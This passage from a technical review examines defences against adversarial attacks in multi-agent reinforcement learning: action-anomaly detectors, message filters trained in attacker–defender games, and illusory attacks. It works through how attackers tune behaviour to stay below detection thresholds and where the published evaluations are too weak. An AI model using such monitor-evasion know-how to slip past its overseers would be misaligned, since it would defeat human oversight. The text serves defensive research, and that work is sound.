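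$$z_t = \ln\frac{p_t(a_t)}{\max_a p_t(a)}, \qquad c_t = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{l=t-w+1}^{t} z_l$$

Here $p_t(a)$ is the predicted probability of action $a$, and $a_t$ is the action taken. The agent raises an alarm when $c_t$ falls below a threshold $\beta$. In the experiments, an alarm from any one teammate counted as a detection.

Suppose the predictor gives three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their scores are 0, −0.69 and −1.79, and an honest agent that follows these probabilities has an average score of −0.39. If the threshold is −0.5, an attacker who always takes the least likely action soon sets off the alarm. But an attacker who takes that action in 28% of steps, nearly three times as often as an honest agent would, and the most likely action in the rest has an average of −0.5.

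Dividing by the highest probability makes the score depend on how confident the prediction is. If the prediction gives every action the same probability, they all score 0, and the attacker can take any of them without making detection more likely.

### The attacker's constrained problem

Kazari and colleagues assume an attacker with access to the predictions and thresholds of every other agent. This attacker wants to do as much damage as possible while keeping its expected score at or above every threshold:

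$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}(-R_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[c_t^i\right] \ge \beta_i \ \text{ for every step } t \text{ and observer } i$$

where $R_t$ is the team's reward. They call an attack that meets the constraint expectedly undetectable. The name promises too much, because the constraint only covers the average. If an attack's expected score is exactly at the threshold, its actual score may be below it about half the time, and one crossing is enough for an alarm. The definition also leaves out some attacks that a defender should worry about. An attack that escapes detection in 99 episodes out of 100 can still have too low an average if its score in the remaining episode is very bad.

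This problem is hard to solve because the windowed average depends on earlier steps as well as the current one. Kazari and colleagues therefore replace the constraints at every step with a single constraint per observer on the discounted total:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} z_t^i\right] \ge \frac{\beta_i}{1-\gamma}$$

Any attack that meets the original constraints also meets the relaxed constraint. The original constraints require the expected average score over the first $T$ steps to be at least $\beta_i$ for every $T$. Multiplied by $1-\gamma$, the discounted total is a weighted average of those averages, with weights $(1-\gamma)^2\gamma^{T-1}T$ that sum to 1, so it is also at least $\beta_i$. The reverse doesn't hold. The relaxed constraint lets an attacker behave very normally early on and then take a series of unlikely actions that a windowed score would catch.

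The relaxed problem therefore allows every attack that the original allows, and some others. Its best attack does at least as much damage as the best expectedly undetectable one, which gives the defender an upper bound on the damage. But the bound is guaranteed only if the relaxed problem is solved to optimality. Suppose the best expectedly undetectable attack lowers the team's score by 10 points and the best relaxed attack lowers it by 12. If training finds a relaxed attack that lowers the score by 7, a defender who uses 7 as the upper bound will underestimate the possible damage.

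To search for the best attack, Kazari and colleagues turn the constraint into part of the attacker's reward:

$$-R_t + \sum_{i} \lambda_i z_t^i$$

Each weight $\lambda_i$ sets the penalty for looking abnormal to observer $i$. An outer loop is meant to raise the weight when the attack is too visible to that observer and lower it when the attack is less visible than the constraint allows. The procedure converges on the optimum if the scores are bounded, the unattacked policy meets the constraint with some margin, and reinforcement learning finds a good enough attack in every round. The last condition is the doubtful one because it is hard to check.

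Kazari and colleagues leave the outer loop out of their experiments. They chose several sets of weights, trained one attack for each over 20,000 episodes, and measured the damage and the detection rate. They don't report a solution to the relaxed problem for a given threshold, so their results cover particular attackers but not the upper bound that the theory would provide.

### Damage and detection in four games

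Kazari and colleagues first tested two attackers that ignore the detector. One replaces the compromised agent's actions with the ones that lower the team's reward most. The other alters the agent's observations so that its own policy chooses harmful actions. The window covered the whole episode so far. The table gives the AUC over 400 episodes per attack.

| Game | Team | Harmful actions | Altered observations |
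|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 5 | 1 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft, MMM | 10 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Simple Tag | 3 | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 5 | 0.979 | 0.873 |

In the MMM battle, which lasts at most 150 steps, both attackers set off an alarm within 10 steps on average, with almost no false alarms. When the attack began at a random point in the first half of the episode, the average delay was about 20 steps or less. In Tag, where three agents hunt a prey for 25 steps, detection took a larger share of the episode. Tag has only five actions, and in the first few steps the predictors rate them as almost equally likely, so even a hostile agent scores close to 0.

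In three of the four games, the adaptive attackers faced a trade-off between avoiding detection and harming the team. As the weight on staying undetected rose, the compromised agent behaved more like an uncompromised one, and the team recovered more of its performance.

Level-Based Foraging was the exception. One adaptive attack did as much damage there as the attack that ignored the detector, and it was detected in only about 20% of episodes. Kazari and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The agents' observations may have too little in common for one agent to predict another's actions, which also limits how well a receiver can check or replace a message. Or the game may require such precise cooperation that a small change in one agent's behaviour ruins the result. For example, if two agents must lift an item in the same step, an agent that arrives one step late looks almost normal, but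 the team still fails to collect the item.

The second cause would be a problem for any detector that measures how unusual something is, including one for messages. A receiver is vulnerable in this way when its two best actions have nearly equal Q-values, and the term that Zhang and colleagues designed to widen that gap for lost messages would also help here.

This detector monitors actions, so like BARD-MARL, it could flag agents misled by false messages instead of the sender. A designer could apply the same score to messages by predicting a teammate's next message instead of its next action, but Kazari and colleagues didn't test this.

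### The same idea with continuous actions

A message is a vector of continuous numbers, so the group's later work is closer to the message problem in its mathematics. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of action probabilities with a Gaussian distribution over the teammate's action, which may have several entries. The network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The score becomes

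$$z_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}(a_t-\mu_t)^{\top}\Sigma_t^{-1}(a_t-\mu_t)$$

which is minus half the squared distance between the action and the prediction, measured in predicted standard deviations. If honest actions follow the predicted distribution, the score has a mean of $-d/2$ and a variance of $d/2$, where $d$ is the number of entries. The mean stays the same in every situation, so the detector only has to look for a shift away from it.

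The detector does this with CUSUM, a standard method that adds up small deviations over time. For scores that are too low, it computes

$$S_t = \max\left\{0,\ S_{t-1} + \frac{-d/2 - z_t}{\sqrt{d/2}} - w\right\}$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes a threshold. Here $w$ is an allowance for ordinary variation and no longer the length of a window. A second sum does the same for scores that are too high. In the game Multiwalker, $d$ is 4 and $w$ is 0.5, so honest scores average −2 with a standard deviation of 1.41. An attack that lowers the average by one standard deviation adds 0.5 to the sum at each step and would reach a threshold of 5 after about ten steps. One that lowers it by half a standard deviation or less produces no upward trend, although chance could still push the sum over the threshold.

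The constraint also leaves the attacker some freedom because the score depends on an action's distance from the prediction, not its direction. In Multiwalker, every action exactly two standard deviations from the prediction scores −2, the average for honest agents, and adds nothing to either sum. The optimiser treats all these actions as equally safe and can choose the most harmful. But with several observers, the action must lie at the right distance from each of their predictions.

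The table gives the team's average reward in four simulated games, over 500 episodes per condition, with the detector's AUC in brackets. The two adaptive attackers could see the detector's scores and trained with different weights on staying undetected.

| Game | No attack | Harmful actions | Random actions | First adaptive attacker | Second adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | −12.7 | −107.6 (0.996) | −75.6 (0.995) | −96.9 (0.929) | −89.6 (0.954) |
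| Tag | 101.8 | 64.9 (0.993) | 68.1 (0.843) | 65.1 (0.988) | 69.2 (0.968) |
| World Comm | 37.6 | 26.7 (0.995) | 30.4 (0.677) | 27.8 (0.992) | 30.1 (0.912) |
| Pistonball | 228.6 | 83.1 (0.999) | 202.1 (0.997) | 95.5 (0.907) | 139.3 (0.876) |

The AUC is between 0.876 and 0.992 against the adaptive attackers, but 0.677 against random actions in World Comm. The team lost 7.2 points to those random actions, two thirds of what it lost to the most damaging attack. Kazari and colleagues nevertheless call this loss negligible and conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can go partly undetected.

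In Tag, the random attacker did slightly more damage than the second adaptive attacker and was much harder to detect. In World Comm, it did almost the same damage with a far lower AUC. An attacker who knows the detector should be able to do at least as well as one who acts at random, so the adaptive training clearly did not find the best stealthy attack. In Multiwalker, the second adaptive attacker did less damage than the first and was easier to detect.

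Part of the reason may be the training reward, which penalises the distance between each step's score and the honest average, while the alarm depends on the accumulated sum. Even honest scores vary around their average from step to step, so the attacker was penalised for variation that would never have set off an alarm. An attacker trained on the sum might do better, and the reported AUCs probably overstate the detector's performance.

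When Kazari and colleagues treated the entries of an action as independent, the AUC against random actions fell from 0.99 to 0.73 in Multiwalker and from 0.84 to 0.53 in Tag. A message detector that checks each number separately could fail in the same way, since a false message may contain values that are ordinary individually but unusual in combination.

### Repairing a single agent's observations

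*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) presents a defense similar to the message filter, but for a single agent whose observations an attacker alters. It has a detector and a denoiser, which corresponds to the reconstructor, and it leaves the trained policy unchanged. Both parts are recurrent variational autoencoders, so they use earlier observations as well as the current one. The detector learns to rebuild normal observations and flags an observation if any entry differs from the rebuilt version by more than a threshold.

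The denoiser needs examples of attacks. To get them more safely, Xiong and colleagues recorded the robot's normal behaviour and computed altered versions of the recorded observations, so the robot never had to move under attack during training. This only works for attacks that an algorithm can compute from a single observation and the trained networks. The researchers trained the denoiser on two such attacks and tested the defence on these and two others.

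The defence was tested on five simulated robots, each with two kinds of trained policy. With no attack, the defended robots kept between 91% and 100% of their reward. Xue and colleagues did not include this check. The gains were large against attackers who didn't know about the defence. For example, one attack alters the observation so that the robot's action differs as much as possible from its usual one. It cut the reward of one version of the Hopper, a one-legged robot, to 390, and the defence raised it to 2,219.

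For the adaptive test, Xiong and colleagues attacked the denoiser and the policy as a single network and added a term aimed at the detector. Compared with the same attacks run without knowledge of the defence, the adaptive attacks lowered the reward in 16 of the 40 combinations of robot, policy and attack, by at most 28%. The reward rose in 23 combinations and stayed the same in one. Xiong and colleagues suggest that fooling the detector and the policy at the same time is difficult, and that the random draws inside the autoencoders make the attacker's task harder.

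The rises are better evidence of a weak attack. One of the four attacks trains a policy to minimise the robot's reward. The attacker could have kept its policy from before it knew about the defence, so with enough training it should never do worse. Yet the robot's reward rose in five of the attack's ten cases. The clearest example is the Hopper, whose reward rose by 63%, from 2,219 to about 3,600, when the attack became adaptive. It earned 3,506 with the defence and no attack, so the adaptive attack was no longer doing any harm.

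The attack may also have had the wrong objective. According to the main text, it should reduce the difference between the detector's input and output, which triggers an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. The formulas in the appendix instead maximise the difference between the detector's output and the true observation, so an attack built from them would not be optimised to stay below that threshold.

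### Does randomness in a defence help?

Randomness can help in principle, because the attacker has to commit to an alteration $\delta$ before the defence makes its random draw $u$. If $L(\delta, u)$ is the damage, then

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_u\left[L(\delta,u)\right] \ \le\ \mathbb{E}_u\left[\max_{\delta}\ L(\delta,u)\right]$$

The right side is the damage an attacker could do if it could foresee the random draw, and the gap between the two sides is how much the randomness reduces that damage. The attacker can still optimise the left side by averaging gradients over many draws. If the noise in a single gradient is three times as large as the signal, averaging over 100 draws reduces it to 0.3 times the signal. An evaluator who skips this averaging can conclude that a defence is robust when the attack failed only because its gradients were too noisy.

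Xiong and colleagues describe no such averaging, and they didn't test their defence without the random draws, so their results can't show that randomness helped. Xue and colleagues provide some evidence against relying on it. Their detector also uses a random draw to decide which messages to flag, but their retrained attacker still lowered the return. The attacker learned from many episodes, so it averaged over the draws as it trained.

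Researchers studying image classifiers had reached this point earlier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting altered images and defeated all of them with attacks designed for each method. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine recent defences relied on making gradients useless to the attacker, in some cases through randomness. Their attacks, some of which averaged over the random draws, broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

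Adaptive tests then became more common, but many were too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried to evaluate them adaptively. The adaptive attackers that lost to random actions in Tag and World Comm fit this pattern of weak tests. Tramèr later proved, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022), that a robust detector could in theory be turned into a robust classifier for alterations half as large, although the computation would be impractical.

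### Attacks that no detector can distinguish

Some attacks escape every possible detector, because the victim sees exactly what it would have seen without them. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, define them for a single agent whose observations an attacker controls. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of everything the agent sees and does over an episode without an attack, and $\rho_\nu$ the same distribution under attack $\nu$. The attacker minimises the agent's return subject to

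$$D_{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu) \le \epsilon$$

An attack with a divergence of zero that still changes some observations is a perfect illusory attack.

Franzmeyer and colleagues give a one-step example. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 or in state B with probability 2/3, and the right action depends on the state. Without an attack, the agent's average return is 1. An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces it to 0, but the agent then sees A two thirds of the time, and a record of many episodes would give the attack away. A perfect illusory attacker always shows B when the state is A, and shows A half the time when the state is B:

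| True state | Agent sees A | Agent sees B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Total | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The totals in the last row match those without an attack, so the attack can't be detected from any record of observations, however long. Avoiding detection weakens the attack, because the agent sees the true state in a third of the episodes and its average return is 1/6 instead of 0.

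When $\epsilon$ is above zero, the divergence limits how well any detector can do. For a detector with a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and a miss rate $\eta$,

$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\eta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\eta} \ \le\ D_{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu)$$

With a divergence of 0.1 per episode and a 1% false-alarm rate, no detector can catch more than about 13% of attacks from a single episode. Divergences add over independent episodes, so the limit rises to about 65% after ten episodes. If the divergence is zero, the detection rate cannot exceed the false-alarm rate.

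*Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) develops a related measure of detectability for attacks that change an agent's actions. Finding the best stealthy attack is hard in general, so the paper replaces this measure with an upper bound. The resulting attack is at least as stealthy as the bound indicates but may not be the most damaging one. By contrast, the optimum of the relaxation by Kazari and colleagues can only overstate what a stealthy attacker can do.

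Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained illusory attacks in four simulated control tasks against a learned detector that used CUSUM and had a 3% false-alarm rate. The detector caught two earlier kinds of attack almost every time but rarely caught the illusory ones. This setting is hard for the defender because the attacker had a model of how the environment behaves and the researchers adjusted $\epsilon$ to the detector's sensitivity. Ten people also watched videos of two of the tasks and were about as likely to call an illusory attack suspicious as an unattacked video. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

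An attacker who controls one sender's messages is more limited than this, because the receiver still has its own observations. Suppose the enemy is equally often in the north and in the south, and the compromised Overseer always reports the opposite. Half of its reports are north and half are south, as they would be without an attack, so a detector that reads only the Overseer's messages can do no better than chance, however much training it gets. But a Roach that goes south and finds nothing there has received a false report, which rarely happens without an attack, so a detector that compares reports with later observations has some evidence of the attack.

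The attacker can reduce the average evidence per battle by lying only occasionally. If honest reports turn out wrong in 2% of battles because the enemy has moved, and the attacker sends a false report in 10% of battles, then 11.8% of all reports are wrong. The divergence is then about 0.068 per battle. By the inequality above, no detector that counts wrong reports can catch 90% of such attackers at a 1% false-alarm rate in fewer than 33 battles.

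## Does training against a changing attacker make the filter hold?

A filter trained against one frozen attacker becomes much less useful once the attacker retrains. Defenders can retrain the filter too, but then the attacker can retrain again. Xue and colleagues treat this as a game and look for a defence that holds up however the attacker responds.

### The game between filter and attacker

One player chooses a filter $\zeta$ and the other chooses an attacker $\xi$. The filter's payoff is the team return, and the attacker's payoff is the same number with the sign reversed, which makes the game zero-sum. The filter player wants the highest return it can secure against the worst attacker:

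$$\max_{\zeta}\ \min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, \xi, \zeta\right]$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two filters and two attackers. The table gives the team return for each pairing.

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 38 | 27 | 27 |
| Filter 2 | 30 | 36 | 30 |

If the filter and the attacker each train only against the other's latest version, they cycle through the same strategies. Filter 1 works better than filter 2 against attacker 1, but attacker 2 does more damage to filter 1. Filter 2 works better against attacker 2, but attacker 1 does more damage to filter 2, which makes filter 1 the better choice again.

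The best single choice is filter 2, which guarantees 30, but choosing between the filters at random does better. If the defender uses filter 1 with probability $p$, the team expects $30 + 8p$ against attacker 1 and $36 - 9p$ against attacker 2. These are equal at $p = 6/17$, where the team expects about 32.8. The attacker also does best by choosing at random. If it uses attacker 1 with probability $9/17$, the team expects about 32.8 with either filter. Together, these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, so neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

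The mixture helps only while the attacker doesn't know which filter is in use. An attacker who knew would always pick the more damaging reply, and the team would expect $\frac{6}{17}\cdot 27 + \frac{11}{17}\cdot 30$, or about 28.9, which is less than filter 2 guarantees on its own. A compromised agent remembers the episode so far, so it might work out the filter from how its teammates respond.

### Policy-space response oracles

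Real filters and attackers are neural networks, and nobody can list them all in a table. Xue and colleagues use policy-space response oracles, a method that builds the table gradually. An oracle here is a training run that finds a best response, meaning the policy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. The loop runs as follows:

1. Start with a small set of filters and a small set of attackers.
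2. Play every filter against every attacker and record the average team return.
3. Solve this small game for its equilibrium mixtures.
4. Train a new attacker against the mixture of filters and a new filter against the mixture of attackers, drawing opponents at random from each mixture.
5. Add both to the sets and return to step 2.

The loop stops when the best responses are already in the sets, or after a preset number of rounds. The new attackers and filters train with the same PPO objectives as before, so only their opponents change.

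In the example, suppose step 4 produces a third attacker, against which filter 1 earns 25 and filter 2 earns 26. The old mixture earns only about 25.6 against it, and the defender does best by always using filter 2, which guarantees 26. The next filter therefore trains against attacker 3 alone. Suppose it earns 34 against attacker 3 but only 29 against attacker 1 and 31 against attacker 2. The old filters stay in the set because the new one guarantees only 29 when used alone, while choosing filters 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of about 0.20, 0.15 and 0.65 guarantees 31.0.

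The guarantee had fallen from 32.8 to 26 without any change to the filters. The 32.8 was true only of the two attackers in the table. Exploitability measures how far a pair of mixtures is from a real equilibrium. With $U$ for the team return, $\sigma$ for the filter mixture and $\mu$ for the attacker mixture, it is

$$\max_{\zeta} U(\zeta, \mu) - \min_{\xi} U(\sigma, \xi)$$

Exploitability is zero at a Nash equilibrium. The third attacker shows that the exploitability of the first pair of mixtures was at least 7.2. But if the training run in step 4 had failed to find that attacker, the loop could have stopped with an apparent guarantee of 32.8.

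### What the game-trained filters achieved

Xue and colleagues compared game training with ordinary training against a single attacker. The table gives the average team return under attack (higher is better).

| System and game | Game training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| CommNet, Predator Prey without penalty | 41.75 | 40.74 |
| CommNet, Predator Prey with penalty | 35.38 | 31.91 |
| TarMAC, easy Traffic Junction | −4.08 | −4.24 |
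| TarMAC, hard Traffic Junction | −9.33 | −9.80 |
| NDQ, three Banelings | 12.36 | 11.32 |
| NDQ, Overseer and two Roaches | 17.70 | 16.33 |

Game training came out ahead in all six, by between 2% and 11%. Whether this shows robustness depends on which attackers the averages cover. For the game-trained filter, the score is

$$u = \sum_i p(\xi_i)\, \bar{R}(\zeta^{br}, \xi_i)$$

where $\zeta^{br}$ is a single best-response filter, $\xi_i$ is an attacker from the set built during training, $p(\xi_i)$ is the probability of choosing it, and $\bar{R}$ is the average return over 16 episodes. The ordinary filter has only one attacker in its score. The two columns therefore describe different filters against different opponents.

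This probably puts game training at a disadvantage, because the later attackers in the set trained against filters and should be harder to handle than one that trained on an undefended team. The comparison would be fairer if both filters had faced the same attackers.

More importantly, the score is an average over attackers from the training set, and Xue and colleagues don't report training a new attacker against the final mixture. A filter that can prepare for a known mixture of attackers does at least as well as one that has to commit first, so in theory the best-response return is at or above the true value of the game, while the return a filter is guaranteed against any attacker is at or below it. In the example, filter 1 earns 32.8 against the equilibrium mixture of the first two attackers, but only 27 against attacker 2 alone and 25 against attacker 3.

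The retraining experiment on CommNet and NDQ comes closest to testing the filters against a fresh attack. The attackers trained against filters sampled from the game's own filter set and needed more experience to succeed than an attacker facing no filter, so the filters did make attacks harder to learn. But Xue and colleagues present these attackers as a step in the loop, after which the filters train again, and they do not report the same test after the last round.

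The returns in the table also aren't comparable with the CommNet returns from the earlier experiments, because they must be on different scales. In those experiments, the unattacked team earned about 38 in the easier version of Predator Prey, so on the same scale, a score of 41.75 under attack would mean that the attack helped.

Xue and colleagues report returns, success rates and win rates for the best-response filters, but don't state which attackers the filters faced. With these filters, CommNet's return was 37.76 and 30.52 in the two versions of Predator Prey. TarMAC succeeded in 97.37% of episodes on the easy Traffic Junction and 93.43% on the hard one, compared with 96.41% and 93.23% with the ordinary filter. NDQ won 66.25% of the Baneling battles and 57.50% of the Overseer battles, where the ordinary filter had levelled off at about 60% and 55%. The gains are small except in the Baneling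 battles, and the Overseer result has a margin of ±9.10 points.

The advantage of game training is harder to see with two attackers. In the easier version, CommNet scored 41.64 ± 1.90 with game training and 41.25 ± 1.21 with ordinary training. In the harder one, it scored 36.83 ± 1.71 and 35.27 ± 0.66. The error ranges overlap in both. TarMAC scored −0.70 with game training and −0.80 with ordinary training on the easy Traffic Junction, and −0.90 and −1.00 on the hard one. These scores are far better than the −4.08 and −9.33 with one attacker, which makes little sense unless the scale changed again.

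### An outside test of the filter

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, tested the message filter on teams its inventors hadn't used. They also built a competing method, DMAC, which retrains the team itself. In many teams, a few links carry most of the messages. In one StarCraft team, for example, 30% of the links carried nearly 70% of the communication. DMAC trains an adversary to block links between pairs of agents, rewarding it for lowering the team's return and penalizing it for each link it blocks. The team then trains with those links blocked and learns to spread its communication more evenly.

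The table gives win rates (%) for teams using T2MAC, a system in which agents learn whom to talk to. The attacker used reinforcement learning to find which messages lower the team's reward.

| Game (number of agents) | No attack | No attack, filter | Attack | Attack, filter | Attack, DMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft (9) | 81.2 | 80.9 | 27.8 | 33.2 | 60.4 |
| Cooperative Navigation (7) | 87.4 | 84.9 | 30.1 | 39.8 | 62.7 |
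| Traffic Junction (10) | 91.7 | 90.8 | 45.8 | 47.4 | 70.4 |
| Predator Prey (8) | 88.6 | 88.0 | 37.9 | 38.2 | 66.3 |

The filter recovered between 1% and 17% of the performance lost to the attack, compared with nearly three quarters in the original experiment with TarMAC on the easy Traffic Junction. On a second communication system, I2C, it added between 2.5 and 7.2 points. The results also give some idea of how the filter affects a team that is not under attack, which the original experiments left open. Without an attack, T2MAC teams lost between 0.3 and 2.5 points. Ma and colleagues attribute the StarCraft loss to the filter altering correct messages. I2C teams lost up to 0.8 points in two games and gained up to 1.0 in the other two.

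This is weak evidence on game training, though. Ma and colleagues describe the baseline as a two-stage message filter but don't say in the main text whether they ran the response-oracle loop or how many senders the attacker controlled. A filter built to repair one message per step would struggle if several were false. Ma and colleagues also had no particular reason to tune a rival method well.

DMAC's large advantage needs the same caution. Ma and colleagues write that the retrained StarCraft team faced "the same attack" as the original one, which could mean the attacker never adapted to DMAC. In Traffic Junction, random messages did more damage to the T2MAC team than the learned attack did (43.6% against 45.8%), so the learned attacker had not found the worst messages there. Still, DMAC trained only on missing messages and then coped with false ones, probably because a team that relies on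 many links loses less when one of them carries a false message.

### False alarms need a limit of their own

Xue and colleagues' game always includes an attacker, so training never rewards the filter for leaving an honest team alone. Adding a harmless attacker to the set wouldn't change this, because the equilibrium would normally give it a probability of zero, since it doesn't hurt the team.

A limit on false alarms has to be a constraint in the game. *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (Petrova, Horak and colleagues, 2020) does this for computer networks, where an attacker tries to smuggle data out among ordinary traffic. The attacker picks an action worth $R$ and receives that amount only if the detector misses it. The detector chooses how often to flag each kind of event, but may flag at most a share $\phi$ of ordinary events (5% in the experiments).

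When the detector can see the attacker's action directly, the best rule has a simple form. For some value $V$, it flags an event worth $R$ with probability

$$\max\{1 - V/R,\ 0\}$$

The attacker then expects $V$ from any action worth more than $V$ and can't gain by switching between them. A lower $V$ means more flags, so the defender lowers $V$ until the false-alarm rate reaches the limit.

For messages, $R$ would be the damage a message could do if it were false. Suppose that 90% of honest messages could do at most 2 points of damage if false, 8% could do 5 points and 2% could do 20 points. With a 5% limit on the average false-alarm rate, $V$ is about 2.9. The detector flags none of the first group, 41% of the second and 85% of the third. It stays within the limit but flags most of the honest messages that matter most. A limit on the average therefore isn't enough for a team that depends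 on a few critical messages. The designer could set a separate limit for those, but that would raise $V$.

Petrova and colleagues' harder case resembles message corruption more closely, because the detector receives only the sum of the attacker's activity and an ordinary user's, just as a message filter may receive only the clean message plus a perturbation. No simple formula exists here, so they train a neural network in a loop. In each round, they search for the best attack on the current detector, adjust the detector to flag that attack more often, and raise or lower the penalty for false alarms depending on whether their rate is above or below the limit.

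At the end, they mix two of the detectors saved during training. The mixture's false-alarm rate is the weighted average of the two rates, and an attacker who doesn't know which detector is running can gain at most the weighted average of its gains against each. The same step would work in the filter game. If filter 1 in the example flagged 2% of honest messages and filter 2 flagged 8%, a 5% limit would require using filter 1 at least half the time. The guarantee against the first two attackers would then drop from 32.8 to 31.5.

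Petrova and colleagues then ran a new search for the best attack on each trained detector. This test is missing for the message filter. On 20,000 real network queries with three features, the best of 30,000 sampled attacks scored 58.75 against their detector and 85.83 against the best of four standard ones. In separate tests on artificial data, the trained detector's average false-alarm rate on new data stayed between about 4.8% and 5.5%, so the false-alarm limit held approximately.

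*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) uses a response-oracle loop to decide which security alerts to investigate. It enforces the attacker's budget only on average, which gives the attacker more freedom than a strict limit would, as does the relaxed problem of Kazari and colleagues.

### When the training attackers miss something

Training both sides at once, without keeping old opponents, takes less computation than a response-oracle loop. Chen, Nguyen and Hassanaly (2024) tried this in *Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Proactive False Data Injection Detection*, using a simulated power grid with ten buses (connection points). The attacker changes the control setting of one device at a time to destabilise the grid's frequency. Every six steps, the detector must identify the bus under attack or report no attack. It receives a reward for a correct answer and an equal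 penalty for a wrong one, with no separate limit on false alarms.

In five training runs, the co-trained detector was right in 63% to 77% of checks against the attacker it had trained with. A detector trained beforehand on artificial attacks was right in 36% to 61%. But against a simpler attacker that held one device at a harmful setting for the whole episode, the detector trained beforehand did better on every bus except bus 6, which the co-trained attacker had often targeted.

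Chen and colleagues improved this by starting the co-trained detector from the older detector's weights. The new detector matched or beat the older one on the constant attacks and still did better against the attacker it trained with, at 33% to 46% accuracy compared with 12% to 33%. Accuracy was lower than before because the attacker had learned to hide better, though the attacker also caused about half as much disturbance. For a message filter, the equivalent would be to start the training loop with varied attackers, including random and simple hand-made ones, so that the filter has to keep handling them.

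Every attacker in the filter game perturbs a sender's message before the filter reads it. The game doesn't include attacks on a single link, like those of Standen and colleagues, or coordinated attackers. More rounds of training wouldn't add them, because each round searches only among policies of the same form.

Another approach is to vary the disruption by design. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly split a team into two groups, hide from one group the parts of its observations that reveal most about what the other is doing, and change actions so that the groups coordinate less. Each split produces a different breakdown, and the team learns to cope with many of them. They report better results than earlier robust training methods under several attacks, and also when some agents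 are missing. They disturb observations and actions but not messages, so they have not shown that the same variety protects a communication channel.

Training against a wider range of attackers takes more computing time. Every round of the response-oracle loop trains two new networks through many simulated episodes and adds pairings to the table. With ten filters and ten attackers, adding one of each creates 21 new pairings, or 336 episodes at 16 per pairing. The training usually takes longer than filling in the table. In Petrova and colleagues' much simpler game, the search for best responses took more than 93% of the run time with only three features, and a problem with twenty features took over 14 hours on average. Stopping the search early saves time but risks missing the most damaging attacker. The survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) cites work on making the loop more efficient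 and its policies more diverse.

A designer who retrains the team would probably also have to rebuild the sets of filters and attackers, because two teams trained on the same game can settle on different meanings for their messages.

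## What happens when honest messages change?

A message filter learns what a team's honest messages look like at one point in time. If those messages later change, which is called drift, the filter may flag them even though nobody has attacked the team. Xue and colleagues avoided drift by freezing the team's policies and testing the filter on the same team in the same game, but a team in real use would change.

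### Where drift comes from

- **Learning.** The agents keep training after the filter is finished, so their messages change along with their actions.
- **Replacement.** A new agent, trained elsewhere, takes over from an old one. Only one sender's messages change, which is also what an attack on one agent looks like.
- **Surroundings.** A camera ages, traffic gets heavier or a new type of enemy appears. The policies stay the same, but they receive different observations and so produce different messages.
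- **Adaptation to an attack.** The honest agents retrain alongside a misleading teammate, as Blumenkamp and Prorok's did, and learn to send and read messages differently.

Some systems are designed to change their messages when the environment changes. In *Communicating Unexpectedness for Out-of-Distribution Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), each agent predicts its next observation and sends its teammates an encoding of the prediction error along with its ordinary message. These messages should change most when something unfamiliar happens, so a filter trained in familiar conditions would probably flag them as corrupted just when the team needs them.

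### Why learned messages drift easily

Only joint training fixes what a learned message means. Suppose a sender transmits the vector $m$, and the receiver's network begins by multiplying it by a matrix of weights $W$. Let $M$ be any invertible matrix. If all senders switch to $m' = Mm$ and all receivers to $W' = WM^{-1}$, then

$$W'm' = WM^{-1}Mm = Wm$$

The receivers compute the same thing as before, so the team takes the same actions and earns the same return. The same holds for CommNet, which averages messages, because multiplying every message by $M$ multiplies the average by $M$.

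The simplest case is a change of sign. In the Baneling battle, the message entries had means between about −3 and −13 and a standard deviation of 1, so flipping the sign would move each entry by about 6 to 26 standard deviations. The new messages would be far outside the detector's training data, although the receivers would act as before. Training doesn't make such a jump in one update, but the reward doesn't correct messages that drift.

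Teams that train separately can settle on different codes. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) describes many conventions that work equally well but that other populations can't understand. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (Lo, Foerster and colleagues, 2023) tested this by mixing agents from separate training runs. In its version of Predator Prey, two agents from one run joined two from another run of the same method. These mixed teams averaged a reward of −17.2 with the paper's own method and between −22.9 and −37.9 with three others. In Find-Goal, where three agents look for a goal in a grid, mixed teams needed between 469 and 492 of the 512 steps allowed. All the mixed teams did much worse than teams that had trained together.

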